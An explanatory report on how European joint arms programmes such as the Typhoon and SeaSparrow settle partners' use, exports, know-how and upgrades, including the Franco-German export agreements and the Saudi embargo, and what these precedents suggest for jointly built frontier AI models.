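# Who may use and export a jointly built AI model: evidence from European joint arms programmes

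## What partners in a joint programme have to agree on

When several states or companies jointly fund and build a powerful system, they have to agree on who may use it, who may sell it and who may refuse permission. European governments have argued over this since the 1960s in joint arms programmes, in which several states develop and buy one weapon together. The same questions now arise when states or companies share the cost of building a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

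Arms programmes are useful evidence because weapons, like frontier models, are technology that states hesitate to share even with allies, and because the partners are seldom equals. Parliaments and auditors have also left a long public record. In February 1986 the British defence minister Norman Lamont gave the House of Commons a list of collaborations going back to 1965, with each state's share of the work (Hansard, 1986). *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, counted 64 programmes with 19 partner states in 1998–99. The comparison has limits, most obviously that nobody can copy a fighter aircraft like a file, but the bargaining problem is much the same.

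### How states set up a joint programme

Governments usually start with a memorandum of understanding, a written arrangement that sets out who pays, who builds and who decides. Some use treaties or exchanges of letters instead. The signatories agree on each state's share of the cost. The US Navy describes the Evolved SeaSparrow, a ship-launched missile, as a cooperative effort under a series of such memoranda. For the Block 2 version, seven states set a development target of 883 million dollars at 2011 prices. The United States took 40 per cent of it, Australia 22 and Canada 18, while Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Turkey took 5 per cent each. Five other members of the missile consortium could take part without paying, but they received only summary information and could not use their vote against the paying states' agreed position.

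The states then need a single customer to deal with industry. For the Eurofighter Typhoon, the fighter that Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build together, this is the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency. It deals with Eurofighter, a joint company of the national manufacturers, registered in Munich, which coordinates design, production and upgrades for Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo (Eurofighter 2022). A separate consortium, EUROJET, supplies the engines. It signed a contract with the agency for 52 engines for the German air force alone, but four companies in the four countries will build the modules (EUROJET 2025). In other programmes, one state manages the work. The F-35 Joint Program Office, which carries out the partners' agreement on the American-led F-35 fighter, represents the United States government.

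Much of the bargaining among partners is over workshare, the division of development and production work. Parliaments want jobs in return for money, so the traditional rule matches each state's share of the work to its share of the payments. The Typhoon partners, for example, divide production in proportion to the number of aircraft each orders. States can also balance work across several projects. Lamont lists three Franco-British helicopters that all started in February 1967, of which Britain had 84 per cent of the work on the Lynx, 60 per cent on the Gazelle and 20 per cent on the Puma. The F-35 partners, by contrast, gained a right to compete for work but no guaranteed share of it (Hunter, Sanders and Cohen, *Designing and Managing Successful International Joint Development Programs*, 2016).

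Most joint programmes require every state on the steering committee to agree. The National Audit Office found this rule in 34 of the 44 programmes for which it obtained reliable data on decision-making. In the Eurofighter's early years, officials sought consensus at each of four levels in a structure of some 50 committees. Requiring consensus is slow, but governments accept the delay because each wants protection against being outvoted on how its own money is spent.

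### Four separate decisions

Partners in a joint weapons programme use different clauses to settle each partner's own use of the system, sales to third countries, access to know-how, and later changes. These clauses do not always take the same approach, but arguments about joint weapons often treat the four issues as one.

A partner's own use normally causes the least trouble. States that pay for a weapon expect to operate it under their own command, and the Typhoon air forces have used theirs very differently. According to the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), Royal Air Force Typhoons flew 10,000 hours in 2008–09, while each of the other three partners flew fewer than 4,000. The SeaSparrow partners have agreed in writing that each paying state may use the information the programme generates for its own defence, free of charge.

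Partners also have to agree on sales to third countries, meaning states outside the programme. No SeaSparrow partner may sell the jointly developed missile to a third country without prior written approval from every paying government, so each of them holds an export veto. The partners have agreed, however, not to refuse approval if they would themselves be willing to sell the same equipment to the same buyer. This prevents a government from blocking a partner's sale to win the contract itself, but a government that objects to the buyer can still refuse. Buying the weapon does not give a state a partner's rights. The F-35 office, for example, lists its eight partner states separately from foreign customers such as Israel.

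Know-how covers designs, source code, test data and manufacturing methods. Partners distinguish background knowledge, which a state or company brings into the programme, from foreground knowledge, which the programme creates. The US Department of State's *Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2014), the text of an agreement between four states to test the F-35 together, uses almost exactly this definition. Partners have different rights to each kind of knowledge. In the SeaSparrow programme, a partner may use foreground knowledge for any defence purpose, but may use another's background knowledge only for the programme itself, unless the foreground knowledge is useless without it. The state that supplied the background knowledge decides whether this exception applies, after consulting the recipient. The United States also withheld source code and manufacturing know-how for certain components that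 it had largely paid for.

Many states join partly to learn, but Hunter and colleagues found that they are often disappointed because a partner's technology-security rules keep them from getting the benefits they expected. Disappointed partners are more likely to leave. But Hunter and colleagues also found that states which join at the development stage, with know-how as one of several motives, tend to face lower barriers than states that only buy the finished product.

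Partners also have to agree on later changes, the decision that outsiders most easily overlook. Weapons stay in service for decades and their users keep upgrading them. Every Typhoon upgrade needed the consent of all four nations, which had a suggested 40 working days to answer, but key upgrades took up to seven years to agree and deliver. In June 2004 Britain asked industry to add a ground-attack capability to its earliest aircraft, as a change for British aircraft alone, and the RAF declared it ready for combat in July 2008. For the next batch, industry received the first request in April 2005, and all four nations had to agree on the use of test aircraft and equipment. In 2011, delivery was forecast for June 2012. The auditors traced the delays partly to different needs, since Britain wanted the ground-attack role sooner than the others did. Two upgrades are thin evidence of how much consensus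 delays changes, and industry also took a year to produce an acceptable proposal for the later one. Still, a partner can evidently delay an upgrade without opposing it, by answering late or by having no money that year.

A state may be strong on one of the four and weak on another. For example, most F-35 partners could not directly change the design in the early phases, but officials on both sides told Hunter and colleagues that having the partners in the room helped get their interests considered.

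### How a national licence becomes a veto

Partners in a joint programme can in practice veto exports even if the memorandum gives them no veto. An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods or technology out of its territory to a particular destination. Arms-producing states require one for weapons and for parts made specially for them, and they keep this requirement when they join a joint programme. Lamont told the Commons in 1986 that the memoranda contained arrangements for supply to third parties, but that each government "must be responsible for exercising their national export control regulations".

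That remains British practice. The government's guidance page *Open general export licence military goods* (2012, last updated April 2026) covers a standing licence for the Typhoon. The licence lets British firms export goods, software and technology for producing, developing or maintaining the aircraft, but only to listed destinations and subject to conditions. Kuwait, Qatar and Turkey each joined the list through a separate amendment.

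The workshare rule spreads jobs fairly among the partners, but it also lets each of them block exports by withholding the parts it makes. Suppose one partner signs a contract to sell a jointly built aircraft to a third country and plans to assemble it at home. Another partner makes a section of the fuselage that nobody else has the tools to make, and that partner's government must license its export. The government can refuse, attach conditions or delay its decision, and the seller cannot finish the aircraft without the section. If the refusal comes after delivery, the customer may run short of spare parts. German governments have held up Eurofighter sales to Saudi Arabia and Turkey in this way.

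Brzoska and Küchle (2002), in *Folgen, Auswirkungen und Gestaltungsmöglichkeiten internationaler Abkommen für eine restriktive deutsche Rüstungsexportpolitik*, a study for the research service of the German parliament, describe what happens if the partners make no agreement on exports. Each state applies its own practice, so only sales acceptable to all of them go ahead, and the strictest partner in effect sets the group's policy. A less strict partner may find that intolerable. At the opposite extreme, a state waives its own rules for the parts it supplies and leaves the decision to the selling country. Brzoska and Küchle found that German governments had mostly chosen something close to this waiver because they valued cooperation above enforcing their export rules. They could not waive the rules completely, because German law obliges the government to refuse a licence for weapons of war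 where there is a danger that someone will use them in an act that disturbs the peace, and a promise to a partner does not remove that duty.

Two further instruments give a supplier state some control over goods after they leave its territory. In an end-use undertaking, the recipient promises in writing who will use the goods and for what purpose. Re-export consent is the supplier state's permission, which the recipient needs before passing the goods on to anyone else. The SeaSparrow partners combine the two by approving a sale only if the buyer's government confirms in writing that it will not pass the missile on and will use it only for the purposes they specify.

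States differ in how strictly they control the re-export of what they supply. The United States always requires re-export consent for significant military equipment. Germany, as Brzoska and Küchle describe its rules, treated a part as a product of the country where a manufacturer had permanently built it into a weapon, so German control normally ended there unless a licence condition extended it. In the mid-1990s Berlin also adopted a presumption in favour of licensing parts for firms in NATO and EU countries, as long as the German parts made up no more than about 20 per cent of the finished product's price. This is a de minimis rule, under which a state licenses its parts almost automatically when they fall below a set share of the system's value. A partner's power over a sale therefore depends as much on its own laws and on what it manufactures as on the memorandum.

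### The same decisions for an AI model

For practical purposes, an AI model is its weights, the numbers adjusted during training and stored as a very large file. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Computing power here means specialised chips, usually thousands of them in a data centre. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power. Running it for a handful of users takes far less, but running it for a whole civil service or national economy takes a great deal.

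A partner can either hold a model's weights and run them on its own machines, or have hosted access, which means that it sends requests to a model on someone else's computers and receives the answers. A host can refuse certain requests, record them, limit their number, substitute another version of the model, or cut a user off within minutes. It can do none of this to a partner that holds the weights and has its own chips.

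Two of the four decisions concern deployment, which means making a model available for use inside or outside the project. Deployment inside the project corresponds to a partner's own use of a weapon, and deployment to outsiders corresponds to a sale to a third country. A host that gives an outsider hosted access can later withdraw it. After a single transfer of the weights, however, the recipient can make further copies without a factory or a supply of parts. A promise not to pass the weights on would be about as reliable as the recipient's honesty and computer security.

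Know-how in AI includes the training data, the program code and the methods engineers used to turn them into a working model. A partner with a copy of the weights can use the model for years without being able to train its successor. The line between background and foreground would probably be harder to draw than it is for a missile. If one partner brings a model that it trained earlier, and the project trains that model further, the old and new abilities are mixed in the same weights, and nobody can separate them the way an engineer removes a component. Under the SeaSparrow rule, the partner that brought the original model would decide whether the others needed it to use the joint one, and hence how widely they could use either.

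Fine-tuning changes a finished model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, either to improve it at some task or to alter its behaviour. It costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. A Typhoon partner that wanted an upgrade had to wait for three other governments, but a partner that holds a model's weights can fine-tune it alone without telling anyone. This helps a state with special needs, but it also lets any partner with the weights remove agreed safeguards, such as a refusal to help design biological weapons. A partner with hosted access can fine-tune only if the host offers the service, and on the host's terms.

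The British licence for the Typhoon already covers software and technology, and a state could in principle also require a licence to export a model's weights. Like the partner that makes the fuselage section, the state where the data centre stands or the chips come from can refuse to host or supply the project, whatever its members have agreed among themselves. Refusing to supply chips would take effect more slowly than refusing to host, because chips already delivered would keep working.

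What a departing member keeps depends on whether the partners share the model's weights or only hosted access to it. A state that leaves the SeaSparrow programme gives a year's notice, keeps the information it has received, and remains bound by the rules on sales. Under the same terms, a state leaving an AI project would keep a working copy of the model if the partners had shared the weights, and the remaining members would have to rely on its promise not to share it. A member that had only hosted access would keep only the answers it had saved.

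## The Franco-German export rules of 1972, 2019 and 2021

France and Germany have tried for half a century to limit the power that national licences give each of them over the other's arms sales. They made a secret agreement in 1971–72, a political understanding in January 2019 that became binding that October, and a treaty with Spain in 2021, which Britain has since joined. All three make much the same basic promise, that a government should normally license parts for its partner's sale even if it dislikes the sale.

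### The strictest partner and the laxest partner

Suppose Germany would sell a jointly built missile to ten countries and France would sell it to thirty, including Germany's ten. If each government applies its own policy to the parts it licenses, the missile can go only to the ten, so Germany in effect chooses the customers for a weapon that France helped pay for. If each instead licenses parts for whatever the other sells, the missile can go to all thirty. Germany can keep its ten-country policy for its own sales, but the other twenty countries can order from France, so the more permissive partner decides who can buy the missile.

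Extra partners make either problem worse, because each new member can only shorten the list of customers if every government applies its own policy, and can only lengthen it if every government defers to the seller.

Partners can try to avoid both outcomes by agreeing on customers in advance. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden adopted this method in a framework agreement of July 2000. For each project the partners would draw up a list of permitted destinations. A government could later have a country removed only if conditions there changed substantially, not because its own export policy had changed. It could demand a suspension of up to three months while officials and ministers negotiated, and the country came off the list if they failed to agree. A strict partner therefore has most influence when the list is drawn up. Brzoska and Küchle, who wanted tighter controls, preferred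 this method to the Franco-German one, but by the end of 2001 no government had put an export project under the agreement.

### The Debré-Schmidt agreement

The defence ministers Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt concluded their agreement on 7 December 1971 and 7 February 1972, according to B2's *Les accords Debré-Schmidt sur les exportations de matériels militaires produits en commun*. Neither government would stop the other from exporting weapons they had developed or produced together, and each would license the parts that the exporting country needed. The ministers named six systems: the Transall C-160 transport aircraft, the Alpha Jet trainer, the RATAC artillery radar, the Hot and Milan anti-tank missiles and the Roland air-defence missile. The same terms would apply to later joint developments unless the governments agreed otherwise. Germany kept the right to refuse a licence where its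 law on weapons of war required this, but it had to consult Paris first.

For Germany this was a large concession. Its own principles rarely allowed direct sales to non-allies and never to areas of tension, so France could export Milan missiles to countries where no German firm could have sold them. Exports of Franco-German products rose sharply after 1972, and Brzoska and Küchle argue that the looser practice then spread to Germany's direct exports. During the decade Germany grew from an insignificant arms exporter into one of the five largest, and in 1982 Bonn replaced its eroded principles with less restrictive ones. Other causes must have contributed to that growth. Still, when a government waives its rules for joint products, its manufacturers have a good argument against applying those rules to their other exports.

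German objections were rare, and Brzoska and Küchle name only two. In 1977 Bonn told Paris that it was considering refusing licences for Hot and Milan missiles that France planned to sell to China, but the deal collapsed for other reasons. In 1999 Berlin opposed the delivery of a demonstration model of the Tiger helicopter to Turkey. A briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2018) lists only the same two, but it relies largely on Brzoska and Küchle's study. There were probably more disagreements, since the governments consulted in private and a French seller could drop a doubtful plan before anyone objected.

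Other states still held Germany responsible for exports it no longer decided on. In January 1978 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that Euromissile, the consortium in France that sold Hot and Milan missiles, had agreed in 1977 to supply them to Syria for 500 million marks. Israel pressed Bonn to stop the delivery, although France was handling the sale alone (Leber 2019, *Der deutsch-israelische Raketenstreit von 1978*). Helmut Schmidt, who was chancellor by then, had in 1972 given up most of Bonn's power to stop such a sale.

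By 2000 neither side was content with the agreement. The defence committee of the French National Assembly objected that it had no legal effect in France because it had never been published, and that the German exception left French firms without any guarantee of German parts. In its new export principles of the same year, the German government reserved the right to oppose a partner's sale through consultations whenever its export policy required, which went well beyond the legal exception of 1972. Brzoska and Küchle concluded that Germany would have to amend, replace or ignore the agreement. Germany left it formally in force, and it still applied in 2018.

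### When a German part stops being German

The Debré-Schmidt agreement covered joint weapons. A separate rule had a similar effect for parts that a German firm sold to a foreign manufacturer. German control normally ended once the manufacturer had built the parts into its own product, since officials treated permanently installed parts as used up. As Brzoska and Küchle point out, a weapon made mostly of German parts could therefore reach a country to which Germany would never have sold the complete weapon, even if the German government knew of the plan beforehand.

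A re-export condition in the licence could prevent this, and from 2000 the government asked for an official undertaking to that effect for war weapons and parts essential to them. But such conditions put off customers who want to be free to export, and governments in the 1990s had mostly sided with industry. For recognised industrial projects with firms in allied countries, for example, officials presumed that they would license German parts unless the economics, foreign and defence ministries jointly decided otherwise, so any one of the three could prevent a refusal. The principles of 1982 had already given the same priority to cooperation between governments, as Brzoska and Küchle note.

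The rule on built-in parts did not help French firms that were still waiting for those parts. A 2020 French Senate report on the planned Franco-German-Spanish fighter described licence applications for German components that took more than a year, even where the components made up a small share of the product. Some French companies paid heavy penalties for late delivery or lost contracts, and some began to design "German-free" equipment. The senators thought that German policy had become less predictable since 2013 and now followed domestic politics. German policy was not uniformly strict, since by their figures €3.7 billion of Germany's €6.24 billion of arms exports in 2017 went to countries outside NATO and the EU. For a manufacturer, a licence that may arrive a year late is harder to plan around than a refusal it expects.

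### The 2019 understanding becomes binding

In the Treaty of Aachen, signed on 22 January 2019, France and Germany promised a common approach to exports from joint projects. They had exchanged a short paper on the subject a few days earlier. The defence blog Augen geradeaus! published the paper's text that February in *Deutsch-französische Rüstungvorhaben*, which reported that the German government's spokesman had called the paper a first political understanding on which the two sides would build a formal agreement.

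*France-Germany industrial cooperation in the defence field*, a paper by the two governments, already contains most of the later rules. On major joint programmes, the partners would tell each other about possible sales early and would not object unless their direct interests or national security were at stake. A government had two months to object. The paper also has a de minimis rule for ordinary supplied parts, but the governments left the percentage open.

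France and Germany made the agreement binding through an exchange of letters on 23 October 2019 and set the percentage at 20. They also weakened the rule. Their January promise of licences for small shares had no exception, but in October they added the one for direct interests and national security that applied to joint programmes. They also excluded a long list of goods. According to *Das Deutsch-Französische Abkommen vom 21. Oktober 2019 über Ausfuhrkontrollen im Rüstungsbereich* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2019), that list largely reproduces Germany's own list of war weapons, for which the law in some cases forbids a licence. Leaving these weapons out let the German government accept the 20 per cent rule without changing a statute, and so without a vote in parliament. The rule therefore covers only goods on which German officials already had discretion.

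The two governments soon disagreed about whether the 20 per cent rule applied to existing contracts. France understood the rule to cover spare parts for equipment it had already sold, while Germany later decided that it applied only to future contracts. The senators reported that Germany then made exceptions to its interpretation for a large share of the affected licences.

### The 2021 agreement, clause by clause

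France, Germany and Spain signed the Agreement on Defence Export Controls in Paris on 17 September 2021. The full text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement on defence export controls* (2025), which the British government presented to Parliament with an English translation.

Article 1 covers weapons that two or more of the governments develop together. A government that sees a possible sale to a third country must inform its partners well before formal negotiations start and give them what they need to assess it. Early notice lets partners object before the seller has signed a contract and promised a delivery date, when an objection is much less disruptive. The partners may oppose the sale only in exceptional situations where it would compromise their direct interests or national security. A partner that intends to object must tell the others as soon as possible,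 and within two months of learning of the plan. The governments must then hold high-level talks at once, and the objector must make every effort to propose alternatives.

Article 2 extends the same promise to cooperation between companies, but the governments must first agree, case by case, that a project qualifies. The companies submit a joint description of their work, and the governments may reconsider whether the project qualifies if it changes significantly. The two-month limit and the high-level talks also apply, but the objecting government does not have to look for alternatives. The government of the country where the companies complete the product may also refuse the final export.

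Article 3 is the de minimis rule and covers parts that fall under neither of the other two articles. If one country's parts make up no more than 20 per cent of the value of the finished system, its government must license them without delay, again with the exception for direct interests and national security. The exporting state alone then checks the sale against the international obligations of all the countries involved. The supplier's government may ask for proof that the manufacturer installed the parts, but it may not ask for an end-use certificate.

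The German text has an annex listing 31 categories of excluded goods, including machine guns, howitzers, mortars, bombs, mines, missiles, ammunition, chassis and turrets for battle tanks, engines for manned military aircraft, and complete airframes for combat aircraft. These are the goods that a government most wants to control, and often those that a partner would find hardest to replace.

A permanent body of the member states discusses general problems in applying the rules. Any member can leave on six months' written notice, but it must still honour its commitments on exports for which a company applied for a licence before the withdrawal took effect. A government therefore cannot escape a dispute over a pending sale by leaving.

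### A €100 million example

For example, a French company might assemble armoured vehicles worth €100 million for a buyer outside the agreement, using German parts worth €18 million. The vehicles belong to no joint programme. Because the German share is 18 per cent, Berlin must license the parts promptly unless it declares the sale exceptional, and Paris alone judges whether the buyer is acceptable. The same rules apply to German spare parts and repairs supplied later.

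If the German parts are worth €24 million, the de minimis rule no longer applies, and Berlin decides under its ordinary national rules. It can refuse or attach conditions, and it has no two-month deadline, because that limit belongs to the articles on joint projects. Adding €30 million of training and spare parts would lower the German share of the whole contract to about 18.5 per cent, but the de minimis rule still would not apply, because its calculation leaves out training, maintenance, repairs and spares. The companies could instead ask both governments to recognise their work as a joint project under Article 2, which has no value limit.

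Suppose the German deliveries are again worth €18 million but include €1 million of machine guns. The other €17 million still qualifies, while the guns need an ordinary licence. The French company could probably buy machine guns elsewhere. If the excluded item were the engine of a combat aircraft, replacing it could mean redesigning the aircraft, and the German government would in practice control the whole sale, however small the engine's share of the price.

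The manufacturer also has to trace some parts through other suppliers. If a Spanish firm delivers electronics worth €10 million for the same vehicles and bought €4 million of their contents in Germany, the German share rises from 18 to 22 per cent and the vehicles no longer qualify for the easy route. The manufacturer doesn't have to trace parts from suppliers that account for 2 per cent or less of the system's value. Tracing can also lower a country's share. In an example from the UK government's *Guidance for Certificate of Integration* (2026), a British manufacturer receives 30 per cent of a system from Germany, but half of that delivery originally came from France. Germany's share is then 15 per cent and France's is 18, including 3 per cent that it supplies directly, so both countries stay under the limit.

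Officials can calculate this from suppliers' invoices. Partners that pooled data, engineers and computing power to train an AI model would find it much harder to price each partner's share of the finished weights.

### Who decides what is exceptional

No clause stops a government from calling every sale exceptional. The agreement does not define direct interests or national security, and the objecting government applies both terms itself. The permanent body can only consult, and no court or arbitrator can overrule an objection. When the same wording appeared in 2019, Augen geradeaus! remarked that there was plenty of room for argument about where such interests begin. A government under pressure at home could plausibly say that a scandal over its weapons abroad harms its direct interests.

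The rules mainly make it harder to object to a sale. A government that opposes a joint project's export must now object openly within two months and defend its reasons to its partner's senior officials, rather than leave the application unanswered. This could be a real improvement, since much of the French complaint was about delay. But the agreement sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and silence does not count as a licence. The exception may even make some refusals easier to justify. German officials must give reasons when they refuse a licence for military goods other than war weapons, and the parliament's research service noted that they can cite the agreement's exception.

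Retaliation is probably a stronger restraint. Each member makes parts that the others need, so a government that objects too often can expect its partners to object to its own exports or leave its firms out of the next weapon. That threat works slowly, since redesigning a weapon takes years, and it does little to help a seller whose contract is at risk now. The earlier record also suggests that an agreement's wording matters less than how much a government values cooperation. The Debré-Schmidt agreement had a narrower exception than the present one, yet by 1999 the German government was willing to oppose even the delivery of a single demonstration helicopter.

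### Spain and Britain

Spain had faced the same delays with German components as France, and the French senators had urged Germany to offer Spain similar terms. The three signatories applied the new agreement provisionally from the day they signed it. It entered into force on 9 June 2022, when Spain became the last to complete its domestic procedures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*.

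The British edition of September 2025 still carried a note that the United Kingdom had not acceded. Britain joined on 5 December 2025, without reservations. It could join from outside the EU because members may also admit countries that are party to the framework agreement of 2000. The minister Luke Pollard announced the accession four days later and expected it to reduce the administrative burden of licensing (Pollard 2025, *Defence Export Controls Agreement*). According to the Ministry of Defence's *Government Response to Lords International Agreements Committee 13th Report*, the agreement creates an expectation that members will look favourably on joint exports, but British officials will still judge every application by the same national criteria.

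Britain has since added its own advance list of destinations for which it wants to examine sales more closely. In September 2026 it introduced a standing licence for parts worth up to 20 per cent of a system that a company completes in France, Germany or Spain. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/19* (2026), exporters cannot use this licence if the finished system is going to a destination that it excludes, and need another licence instead.

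Article 1 can apply to existing programmes as well as new ones, according to the UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026), and the Ministry of Defence identifies the British programmes that qualify. The Eurofighter Typhoon is an obvious candidate because Britain, Germany and Spain now belong to the agreement, although Italy, the fourth partner, does not. Britain had not yet joined when Germany held up Typhoon sales to Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

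## Eurofighter Typhoon: German objections to sales to Saudi Arabia and Turkey

The export terms for the Typhoon date from 1986, and the four partner governments have never published them. German ministers' statements to parliament about the terms suggest that Germany had promised not to block any of its partners' sales.

### France leaves the project

In 1983 the air staffs of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain began work on a common requirement for the fighter that became the Typhoon, which was to enter service in the mid-1990s. Exports mattered from the beginning. According to *Eurofighter Typhoon* (Ritchie 2025), an official RAF history, the British defence secretary Michael Heseltine told Margaret Thatcher that the participating states might need 800 to 1,000 aircraft and could expect to sell nearly as many abroad. He also argued that a purely national fighter would cost 15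 to 20 per cent more to develop. He said less about the cost of managing a multinational project, and Ritchie doubts that anyone can now calculate how much of the saving was lost to it.

France wanted a ground-attack aircraft that might also fly from carriers, with at most 14 tons of engine thrust, while the other four gave priority to air combat and wanted at least 14 tons. Industrial interests shaped France's preferences, since an existing engine would have left the French engine maker SNECMA with little work, and the aircraft manufacturer Dassault was already developing its own design. In July 1983 Britain's head of defence sales predicted that France would demand leadership of the airframe and a SNECMA engine. After two years of failed attempts at compromise, France left in August 1985 to build the fighter that became the Rafale.

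France then had to pay for the whole development, but no partner could block its exports by refusing a licence for a fuselage or a wing. The Rafale and the Typhoon have competed ever since. RAND's *Lessons for Industrial Resilience* (2024), a commentary by the defence analyst Stuart Dee, lists India, South Korea, Finland, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland as countries that turned the Typhoon down. India and the Emirates bought the Rafale. Price and performance also counted in those contests, so the results are poor evidence of what France gained by selling alone.

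### Who builds the aircraft and who sells it

BAE Systems and the German arm of Airbus each hold 33 per cent of the Eurofighter company, Leonardo holds 21 per cent and the Spanish arm of Airbus 13 per cent. The production work is divided a little differently. According to Strategy&'s *Sozio-ökonomischer Beitrag der Eurofighter Tranche 4* (2023), a study for industry, Britain does 36 per cent of it (the front fuselage and some rear sections), Germany 30 per cent (the centre fuselage), Italy 20 per cent (the left wing and other rear sections) and Spain 14 per cent (the right wing). Germany also makes the engine's compressors and control unit.

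Each partner makes its own sections of every Typhoon and has its own final assembly line. A Typhoon sold by Britain therefore still needs a centre fuselage made in Germany.

One partner's company normally leads each export campaign. BAE led those in Saudi Arabia, Oman, Qatar and Turkey, Leonardo led in Kuwait, and the German side led in Austria. The leading company negotiates with the customer and usually assembles the aircraft, while the others supply their sections. The leading company's government does most of the lobbying and is embarrassed most if the sale fails. A partner that objects to another partner's customer gives up its share of the production work, but it has not spent years trying to win the sale.

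Countries that buy the Typhoon do not become partners in the programme. The four partner governments made separate arrangements with Austria in 2006 and Saudi Arabia in 2012, but these cover only particular aspects of cooperation, according to the German government's answers to parliamentary questions in the Bundestag's *Deutsche Rüstungsdeals mit Saudi-Arabien und anderen am Jemen- oder Libyenkrieg beteiligten Staaten* (2023).

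### A promise not to hinder sales

Press reports usually describe a formal veto. Turkish Minute's *UK, Germany clear path for Turkey to acquire Eurofighter jets* (2025) and Overt Defense's *Germany Finally Approves Export of Eurofighter Typhoon Jets to Türkiye* (2025) state that all four partners must agree to any export.

The Bundestag's *Lieferung von Eurofighter Kampfflugzeugen an Saudi-Arabien* (2006) contains the German government's fullest account of the partners' export rights. The government told opposition members that, under an agreement of October 1986, the partners may not hinder one another's sales of the jointly developed products. A state that refuses to license its share of the aircraft must let the selling state set up another source for those parts, and must pay for it if necessary. The government also insisted that every German part needs a German licence, whether the finished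 aircraft goes to a partner country or a third one, and that it could refuse one if the legal or political conditions were not met.

In July 2018, members of the Bundestag asked whether Germany's promise not to prevent Eurofighter sales to third parties ruled out an independent German export policy. The government replied that it decides on each licence individually under German law (Bundestag, *Probleme mit Militär-Aufträgen*, 2018). In August, ministers repeated the promise, telling parliament that no partner prevents sales to third parties under the first memorandum of 1986 (Bundestag, *Deutsche Anteile am Eurofighter und dessen Einsatz im Jemenkrieg*, 2018). These statements are compatible if the agreement attaches consequences to refusal without making it impossible.

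A British statement complicates the German account of what the partner governments owe each other. In Hansard (1994), the defence minister Roger Freeman said that during the development phase companies had to inform the partner nations before selling to third parties, and that the nations could forbid a sale or impose conditions. He was describing what governments could require of companies rather than of each other, and only during development, which ended long ago. But he attributed the arrangement to the partners' general memorandum. It is not clear whether one nation could forbid a sale or only all four together.

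Nobody outside the governments can settle this, because the memoranda remain secret. The partners signed seven between 1986 and 1997, most of them classified as "restricted", and have amended them several times since. In March 2023 members of the German parliament asked whether the memoranda contain a veto and whether a state that breaks them owes compensation. The government listed the documents but answered neither question. When other members asked about compensation later that year, it referred them to its previous answer (the Bundestag's *Eurofighter-Kauf Saudi-Arabiens bei Großbritannien*). The public does not know the memoranda's exact wording, whether there is an exception for national law, who decides that another source is necessary, or how long the refusing state has to provide one.

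On the available evidence, Germany has no contractual right to veto a sale but can stop one in practice. Another supplier of the centre fuselage would need drawings, tooling, trained workers and new safety approvals, and a customer would probably wait years. Britain is not publicly known to have ever asked for another supplier.

Such a clause would work much better for an AI model. If the state that hosted a joint model refused to serve an outsider, its partners could run a copy of the weights in another member's data centre within days, provided they had the chips. A state that objected on safety grounds would then have far less power to block access than Germany had to block Typhoon sales.

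### The Saudi embargo

Britain and Saudi Arabia agreed terms for 72 Typhoons in August 2006. Germany had not been asked beforehand but did not object. In its answer to the Bundestag that year, the German government called the sale an important export success, thought it could help stabilise the Middle East, and assumed that Saudi Arabia would not use the aircraft in a war of aggression.

In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition intervened in the civil war in Yemen. Germany continued to license parts for Saudi Typhoons and for Tornados, an older British-German-Italian aircraft, citing long-standing obligations under intergovernmental agreements (the Bundestag's *Rüstungsexporte nach Saudi-Arabien 2015 und 2016*). In March 2018 Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of intent to buy 48 more Typhoons from Britain. Germany's new governing parties had just promised to stop arms exports to countries directly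 involved in the Yemen war, but the government said that August that it had no current plans to revise the Eurofighter memoranda.

Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on 2 October 2018. Germany suspended arms exports to Saudi Arabia that autumn, including parts that German firms supplied to manufacturers in other countries. Two months earlier, the German government had told parliament that no Typhoon partner blocks another's sales.

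By then Britain had delivered the first 72 aircraft, so the embargo initially affected spare parts and weapons, according to Aviation Week's *German Government No Longer Opposing British Sale Of Eurofighters To Saudi Arabia*. It covered even tiny components (The New Arab's *In angry letter, UK 'pressures' Germany to resume Saudi arms sales*). It also held up the Meteor, a long-range air-to-air missile that Saudi Arabia wanted for its Typhoons. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden had developed the missile together, and its manufacturer, MBDA, needed German licences for some of the parts. A government could thus obstruct the aircraft and its missiles separately, through two joint programmes with different members.

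In February 2019 the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, wrote to his German counterpart, Heiko Maas, to demand that Germany exempt joint projects from its embargo on arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He warned of delays to Typhoon, Tornado and Hawk aircraft and of contractual penalties for 500 companies in BAE's supply chain (The Independent's *Germany refuses to bow to UK pressure to resume arms sales*). He also said German manufacturers could lose €2.3 billion in revenue by 2026 (DW's *Germany rebuffs UK over Saudi arms exports*). These were forecasts by a government that wanted the embargo lifted, and nobody has published a full account of the losses. Maas answered that future decisions would depend on the conflict in Yemen.

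Several European governments lobbied Berlin, which later narrowed the embargo to new sales and let existing programmes continue. Germany urged its partners not to deliver complete systems to Saudi Arabia, but Sven Giegold, a German official responsible for exports, later acknowledged that the partners were unwilling to stop. In September 2022 Berlin told parliament that it had approved about €38 million of arms exports for Saudi Arabia, including parts for Typhoons and Tornados that mostly went through Britain. It formally refused only one application for Saudi Arabia that year, worth €588. Refusals don't include applications that companies withdrew because they expected to be refused, so official statistics show little of what the embargo prevented.

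The 48 new aircraft remained blocked. At the NATO summit in July 2023 Olaf Scholz, by then chancellor, ruled out an early decision, and officials indicated that none would come before the next election, due in 2025 (Shephard's *Germany to postpone decision on Eurofighter sale to Saudi Arabia*). But in January 2024 the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, announced during a visit to Israel that Germany would no longer oppose the sale. Saudi Typhoons had been shooting down missiles fired at Israel by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement the coalition was fighting (Jennings's *Germany drops opposition to Saudi Eurofighter sale*).

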